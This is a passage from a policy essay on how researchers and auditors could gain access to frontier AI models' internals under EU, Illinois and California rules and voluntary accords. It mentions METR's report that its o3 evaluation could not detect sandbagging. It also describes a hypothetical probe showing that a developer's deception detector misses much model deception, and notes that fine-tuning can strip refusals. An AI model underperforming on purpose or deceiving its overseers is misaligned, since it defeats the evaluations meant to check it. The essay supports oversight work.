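| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
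| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AVERI's levels have similar names to AL1 to AL3, but they describe how far to trust an audit's conclusion, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe how deep access goes. An auditor still needs deep access to reach a high AVERI level. Depending on the audit's scope and level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. If material is too sensitive to share with the whole team, a few auditors could read it on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

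The levels would help describe a conformance test. The open-weight test can't catch a dishonest host, so a certificate based on it alone would justify only AAL-1 confidence. For AAL-4, the tester would need a way to prove which model produced the activations.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually do this. They let a host prove that it ran a particular computation without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that such privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably for large computations.

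Brundage and colleagues also say that an audit finding should lapse when an important assumption behind it stops being true. A conformance certificate needs the same rule. If developer A rewrites its serving software in March, a test from February is no longer good evidence about its research interface.

### Can evaluators hold out for better terms?

Evaluators have so far tended to accept weak terms and then complain about them in public. In its April 2025 preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, METR reported that the set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. METR also reported that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) uses this case to argue that a regulator needs more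 than an API.

METR's access has improved since then, and its public complaints may have helped. But a developer can usually choose who evaluates its models. Suppose developer A wants one outside evaluation before a launch, and five organisations could do it. Four insist on access to activations and 20 business days, while the fifth accepts a chat interface and a week. A hires the fifth, and the other four lose the work and the chance to examine the model.

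A shared standard strengthens the four evaluators only if the fifth follows it too, or if readers learn to distrust evaluations that don't meet it. Jointly refusing work could be legally risky in the United States. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients for a fixed government fee stopped taking new cases until the fee rose, and in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled this an illegal boycott. A court might well be more lenient toward a refusal over access than one over fees. It would be safer for each evaluator to report, next to its results, which of the standard's conditions the developer had met.

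Evaluators find it harder to resist pressure from a company that pays them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors and write their standards, which the profession had done for itself.

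Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say over its standards. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, sign standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A common fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose would deal with payment, but developers would still control access.

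AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, towards a target of $13 million for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder. Some of that came from employees of leading AI companies, who gave as individuals. Another funder is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, and two of its staff are among the paper's authors. The paper recommends that governments require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks when they bid for public contracts, which may be a sound idea but would also benefit insurers.

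### Would evaluators protect their own position?

Evaluators have more reason to want wide access for themselves than for newcomers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that "the AI evaluation ecosystem" set up an accreditation programme with several tiers. Established evaluators would probably decide what a new one has to prove. If accreditation required a secure facility and a record of past audits, it could shut out university groups, as SAFA's certificates might.

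The rules could also favour large developers. An audit of a whole organisation takes staff time, which Google can spare more easily than a company of 100 people. The proposed baseline applies to every developer whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, so it could include some fairly small ones.

The field of evaluators is small and the same people keep appearing, though I don't think they are plotting anything. Twelve of the 26 people who wrote AEF-1 are also named on AVERI's paper. Evaluators are among the people best qualified to write access conditions, but a body that relied on them alone would define outside research too narrowly. It would also need interpretability researchers who have never done an audit.

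### RUSI's taskforce

The taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute brought more of the parties together. Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists, officials and staff of frontier developers. Between October and December 2025, the taskforce held three online workshops, which covered in turn the risks of evaluation, the risks of each kind of access, and ways to reduce them. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026, and the report came out in May.

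Its main product is a matrix of six types of access against seven security risks, with a severity rating for each combination. The types range from sending queries to reaching internals, training data and the computers themselves. The risks are:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
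- access that continues after it should have ended.

Someone writing access conditions could check the researcher's request against this list. The researcher might leave her file of activations on a shared laptop, somebody might steal her password, or A might forget to close her account when the project ends. Each risk needs a different control, and none is a reason to refuse her the activations. Hurel and colleagues assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both, which would prevent much of the argument over a contract.

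The report ends with three proposals for shared governance: the parties should agree on common terms and access tiers, put secure access into practice through shared standards, and update the framework as threats, laws and testing methods change. The first proposal would supply part of the shared vocabulary and the second would supply many of the access conditions, but neither includes a data format.

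Google paid for at least part of the project, and the project's report includes a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily Google's. (The taskforce's abbreviation, SAFA-TF, resembles that of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a separate body that Google also backs.) Participants included Robert Trager, Esme Harrington and Mathias Vermeulen, who had all written about researchers' need for better access, so the discussion was not limited to developers. The framing still suits developers, because the matrix rates the risks of giving outsiders access but has no column for the risks of withholding it. A standards body could use the ratings and add that column.

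### What Article 92 lets the Commission demand

Evaluators have to ask for access, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can require it. Its AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with general-purpose models. *Article 92* of the Act allows the office to evaluate a model for two purposes. The office can check whether a developer is obeying the Act if the documents it has already requested don't settle the matter. It can also investigate EU-wide risks from the most advanced models, for example after an alert from its panel of scientists.

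The procedure has several steps:

1. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. It consults the European AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. The Commission requests access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request has to give a legal basis, a purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
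4. The AI Office carries out the evaluation, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the details. Access may cover internal tools, source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. It may also include the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer may not add technical constraints that seriously hinder the evaluation.

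No other official text comes this close to calling for activations. The Commission could also ask for the weights and calculate the activations itself, so a developer would gain little by arguing that "system state" means the conversation history and not the residual stream.

Each Commission decision on access must specify the technical means, components and conditions, and may set minimum speeds. The Commission could therefore require a developer to return the residual stream after a named layer for 1,000 prompts within an hour. It may also order the developer to switch off logging of the evaluation, which AISI could only request.

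If the Commission attached the same technical annex to every access decision, every developer would have to build the same research interface before selling to Europeans. But each decision applies to one company, and the regulation doesn't require a common annex, so the Commission would have to choose to write and publish one.

The regulation also suggests that the Commission can resist pressure from industry. The March 2026 draft listed weights, hosting computers, system state and employee-level access. In April the industry association CCIA Europe (2026) asked for "significant improvements" to the draft. The July text still listed all four items and added a duty for independent experts to declare their interests, which Uuk had requested. He had also asked for a rule that evaluations last long enough for the model's complexity, and for the Commission to publish summaries of its findings,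 but the chapter on evaluations includes neither.

The regulation went from published draft to adopted text in just over four months and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. That process was much faster than SC 42's.

### "Appropriate" access in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice covers evaluators that developers bring in themselves. It is voluntary, and developers that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that signatories whose models could pose systemic risks must give external evaluators free access for testing. These signatories must also report on external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of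 Practice*.

The access has to be "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues explain that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes". In their own reading, these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. The Code suggests methods of access that might be enough but doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each one.

"Best practice" is an odd criterion for judging access, because developers largely determine it by what they allow. If none of them lets outsiders read activations, a developer that refuses is following best practice. But once OpenAI lets Goodfire study its models' internals, an evaluator can argue that such access is now part of the state of the art and ask Google for the same. A standard would give developers and evaluators something more definite to cite, and the Commission could strengthen it by saying that it regards a conforming interface as appropriate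 access.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Later that month the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security, monitoring and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the safety questions had gone to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. The Commission also sent these companies guidelines for carrying out external evaluations, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska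 chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. If those guidelines specify access, they are the closest yet to an official definition of "appropriate".

In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and the Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise the office on embedded evaluations.

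As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 to demand access to a model. That isn't surprising after four months, since a compliance check has to start with requests for information. But it means nobody outside the Commission knows what an access decision looks like in practice.

### Strong powers, borrowed expertise

The AI Office has far more legal power than CAISI or AISI, but less experience of testing closed models. Virkkunen told reporters that evaluating models was getting harder because they had become so advanced, and that it took talent, expertise and enough time. The AI Office has a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel first met in person on 23 November (European Commission,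 *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It can review a draft specification, but writing one requires full-time staff. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed a dedicated EU taskforce for evaluation standards.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. The evaluators who know closed models best, such as METR and Apollo Research, have agreements with the developers they would examine. The regulation doesn't ban them, so the Commission can weigh their experience against their ties. Uuk suggests leniency about past ties until August 2028, stricter rules after that, and a ban on current ties throughout. The European Medicines Agency looks back three years. His timetable seems sensible for a field with so few qualified people, but the ban on current ties would exclude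 some of the most useful ones.

The law also covers only models that developers place on the European market, so a developer could keep its newest model out of Europe for a while to avoid the law. Researchers in Brazil or India have no say in the Commission's rules. An American government that already objects to British testing would probably object to a European interface too.

Even in Europe, the researcher with 1,000 statements can't use Article 92, because the power is for the Commission's own evaluations. She could answer a call for independent experts, and if the Commission chose her, she might see more of a closed model than any academic has so far. But she would be working on the Commission's question, under a duty of secrecy, and probably couldn't publish her probe's results.

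Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. The regulator checks the researchers' independence and data security, then sends the platform a request that it has to answer. The AI Act gives no such right to people who study models.

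## What would make developers implement it?

Outside the European Union, developers would mostly be within their rights to ignore a finished standard for research interfaces. If they did, the researcher with 1,000 statements would know how to ask for the residual stream after layer 30 but would have nowhere to send the request. Developers A and B will build the interface only if they gain from it or somebody with power over them insists on it.

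### Why a developer would refuse

The engineering cost is small for a large company. The researcher's statements, at about 12 tokens each, come to 12,000 tokens, which is very little work for the servers. Most of the expense is paying the people who build the interface, vet its users and repair it whenever the serving software changes. Five engineers would cost $1.5 million a year in total, the same as the drafting team, which is 0.3% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. A developer may still refuse to spare them, because few people understand its serving software and it would rather have them work on products.

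Theft and misuse are better reasons, though they apply to some calls much more than others. Export limits would reduce the risk that activations reveal the weights. A visitor could also use fine-tuning to train the model out of its refusals and then ask it for help with a weapon, which reading one layer's activations doesn't allow. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* warns that fine-tuning interfaces might still leak intellectual property, but thinks the overall risk would grow little if, for example, there were one outsider with access for every five employees with access.

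Developers are less likely to mention embarrassment. Suppose A has publicly claimed it can detect deception by its models, and the researcher's probe then shows A's detector misses much of it. The finding would bring A bad press and worry its lawyers. A new Illinois law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A could rely on that exception for its original claim, but it couldn't safely repeat the claim after reading the researcher's paper.

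Developers have made concessions to critics when the request was small. In 2024, researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others often prohibited the kind of testing that finds flaws, so researchers who did it risked being sued or losing their accounts. They asked companies to promise not to sue people doing good-faith research and not to suspend their accounts. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to "academic model safety research". Asking developers to return activations is a bigger request, but the access conditions should include the same two promises.

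### Why a developer might agree

A standard would save repeated work. If six developers each build a separate arrangement with each of ten evaluators, they build 60 arrangements. With a common interface, each developer builds it once and each evaluator writes code for it once, for a total of 16 jobs. Developers and evaluators would still need contracts, but the contracts could be shorter.

Developers may also need similar interfaces for their own staff. The same commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects AI companies to rely less on trusting employees and more on systems that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's access. A company that has built a secure fine-tuning interface for its own engineers can offer it to outsiders at little extra cost. This seems right for fine-tuning and probably applies to activations too, since the company's own interpretability researchers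 need them.

An interface would make a developer's safety claims more believable, because a company with something to hide would be reluctant to open its model to people it didn't choose. But the added credibility would probably do little for sales.

Developers might also hope to avoid stricter rules. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical laws on frontier AI, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer one moderate set of duties to many different ones. This gives it a reason to adopt a standard for research interfaces, but also to keep that standard mild.

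Going first is still unattractive. If developer A opens its model to researchers and developer B doesn't, researchers will find flaws in A's model, and customers may conclude that B's is safer. A common starting date would solve this, but someone has to get B to accept it.

### Illinois requires an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is now law. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the act as the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit.

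The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and receives "all materials reasonably necessary" to do so. An auditor can do most of this by reading documents and interviewing staff. The Act doesn't mention activations or say that the auditor may query the model. The developer can also forbid the auditor to copy anything and require all reading to be done on its premises.

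An auditor might have a stronger case if the framework itself depends on model internals. If A's framework relies on a probe on layer 30 to monitor for deception, an auditor could argue that the probe's readings are necessary materials. A company could avoid this by leaving the probe out of its framework.

The Act also requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This doesn't oblige a developer to adopt any particular standard. But if a developer's framework promises to follow the standard for research interfaces, breaking that promise can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first penalty would be less than the cost of employing the five engineers for a year.

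Another provision could make a federal guideline binding. Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that has equivalent rules on incident reporting and audits, and a developer can choose to follow that document instead of the Illinois rules. If it then ignores the document's requirements, it violates Illinois law. A federal guideline that covered only research interfaces wouldn't qualify, but one that also covered incident reporting and audits might. The developer could still switch back to the Illinois rules.

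The Act removes one small reason for developers to refuse researchers access. Developers have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, but giving a third party a model mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A developer could therefore let a researcher study an unreleased model without having to publish the report.

### California regulates the auditors

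California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. But under the law's text, developers don't have to hire one or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), so the law can't require an audit report, let alone access to model internals.

SB 813 could still help with the access conditions. The agency must consider existing standards when it sets its criteria and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It could require qualified verifiers to know how to work with activations. California would then have auditors who could use a research interface if a developer offered one.

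An earlier draft of the bill gave developers a stronger incentive to submit to checks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records a version in which courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, and anyone suing over harm would have had to prove otherwise. In the final text, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change gives developers less reason to seek certification, but also less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

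AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may conduct or sell a covered audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, and anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks controls needed to comply with state law, which wouldn't include a university experiment on true and false statements.

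The software trade association BSA objected that SB 813 was premature because California didn't yet require companies to have audits. BSA was right about the missing requirement, but MLex (2026) expects the state to introduce audit requirements and calls the two laws a first step towards them.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each committed to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The Accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

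Under the Accord, an outside evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). As in Illinois, this could involve examining the model's internals if the company's detection system reads them. Otherwise, the evaluator could use prompts, logs and interviews. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. One company's evaluator may therefore examine activations while another's reads policy documents.

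The companies also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices". They could adopt a research interface at those meetings, which would include xAI, a company that isn't in the Frontier Model Forum. But Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, didn't sign. The promise to meet doesn't include any role for researchers or evaluators. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

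The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. If Congress enacted them as written, the law would require an outside assessment but let each company decide the depth of access.

### Government contracts

A government can also ask for access as a customer. Cloud companies have long followed NIST's security controls to win American federal contracts, and accredited outside assessors test whether they do. An agency could similarly require sellers of AI models to operate a research interface that passes the conformance test. Of the American options, a contract requirement could most directly require access to internals without a new law.

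Companies take conditions on government purchases seriously, as Microsoft did in the fight over OOXML. But the governments in that case wanted to open their own documents in any program. An agency that buys a language model to summarise reports gains little if a university can read the model's activations, so officials would have to care about outside research for its own sake to impose such a condition.

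American procurement policy has so far tended to limit what developers must disclose. A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and politically neutral. It allowed companies to show neutrality through documents such as system prompts and evaluations, and directed officials to avoid, where practicable, requiring companies to disclose model weights. No government seems to have made research access a condition of buying a model.

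Such a clause is harder to write while the federal framework for reviewing frontier models is secret. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it. If he did, agencies could reuse any suitable access terms it contains in their contracts.

Insurers could have a similar influence if governments required AI companies to carry insurance when bidding for contracts, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. But an insurer would mainly want to know how likely a claim was, and an audit report might be enough for that.

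### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and both have since chosen some. Anthropic offers employee-like access and OpenAI promises "what each evaluation needs," but neither company's published terms specify which interface calls it has to answer.

Even people in the field have found it hard to learn who has what access. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, written before these commitments, a METR employee said that to their knowledge METR had not publicly described its access except for models it had already evaluated. Another commenter suggested that disclosure could lead hackers to target an evaluator with special access, and other organisations to pester the developer for the same terms. Critics replied that a developer can easily say no to such requests, and that evaluators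 should be free to complain. With a published standard, an evaluator could state which calls a developer supports without revealing passwords or private negotiations.

Embedding outside evaluators at AI developers could reduce the demand for a common interface. An embedded evaluator can use the developer's in-house tools and ask the engineers who wrote them about odd results, which no interface allows. The developer can then tell politicians that outsiders already examine its models, while university researchers still wait for access.

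But METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. To run the same experiment at both, its staff have to write it for two sets of internal tools and work out whether the results mean the same thing. They also have to leave the first company's data behind. A common interface would save them that work, and they would know which calls it needed. Embedded evaluators could therefore become its best advocates, but they would have to ask for it, and the METR employee also wrote that METR had some forms of access it didn't use and could get others it didn't request.

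Each of the two companies could start by publishing a list of the calls its embedded evaluators use most. The lists would reveal little about the models, and anyone drafting the standard could compare them.

### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick the least demanding one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federally created clearinghouse accredit and oversee auditing organisations and assign them to audits, so that developers no longer choose. Companies that opted in would pay fees into the system, which would also help fund new auditors.

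The proposal compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where outsiders check the makers' claims. It assigns this checking to private auditors, partly on the expectation that recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will make federal agencies less expert and more partisan. *Loper Bright* ended the rule that judges should usually accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The government would still oversee the clearinghouse, so political pressure could reach it too.

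The assignment of auditors may be the most useful part for a research interface. An auditor that doesn't know whether its next job will be at A or B can't afford to build separate tools for each, so it has a strong reason to want a common interface. The clearinghouse could accredit only auditors who know how to use one, and spend part of the fees on the conformance test.

The weak point is that fees are opt-in, so a company that dislikes being examined can stay out. More companies may do so if the clearinghouse insists on access to activations. Congress would have to make membership compulsory or offer something valuable in return for joining, such as the legal presumption that California dropped. Academic projects would need a separate category, as they would with SAFA's certificates.

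### B calls output-only access compliant

Suppose the standard requires a host to return activations from a named layer. B offers only prompts, replies and probabilities, but announces that its interface complies. The claim is false, and what happens next depends on where B made it and who complains.

| Lever | Who could object | Ground for the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | The state's attorney general | B's framework promised to follow the standard |
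| SB 813 | Somebody suing B over harm | B's audit deserves little weight |
| AB 1405, from 2029 | Anyone, but only against a registered auditor | The auditor approved a false claim in a covered audit |
| White House Accord | B's own evaluator or board committee | None in law |
| Government contract | The agency that bought the model | The contract required a conforming interface |

Illinois has the clearest case if B put the promise in its framework. The annual auditor would have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could sue for a penalty. The case is much weaker if B made the claim only in a press release, because the Act covers false statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's framework, and a claim about a research interface may concern neither. B could also argue that it had misread the standard in good faith. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

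In the European Union, the Commission could demand a model's activations for its own evaluation, whatever the developer called its interface. If an open-source foundation owned the standard's trademark, it could stop the developer from using the name.

American consumer law might also help, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, of skipping its promised annual checks in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. B's claim would be a harder case, because the commission would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers and not just to a few researchers.

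The researcher can't bring any of these cases herself unless B has harmed her, but she can supply the evidence. If she asks B for the residual stream after layer 30 and gets an error message, she can send the message to the Illinois attorney general with the relevant page of B's framework. An employee of B could do the same. The law protects employees who report violations only if they are responsible for dealing with the risk of serious incidents, so it may not protect the engineer who built the interface.
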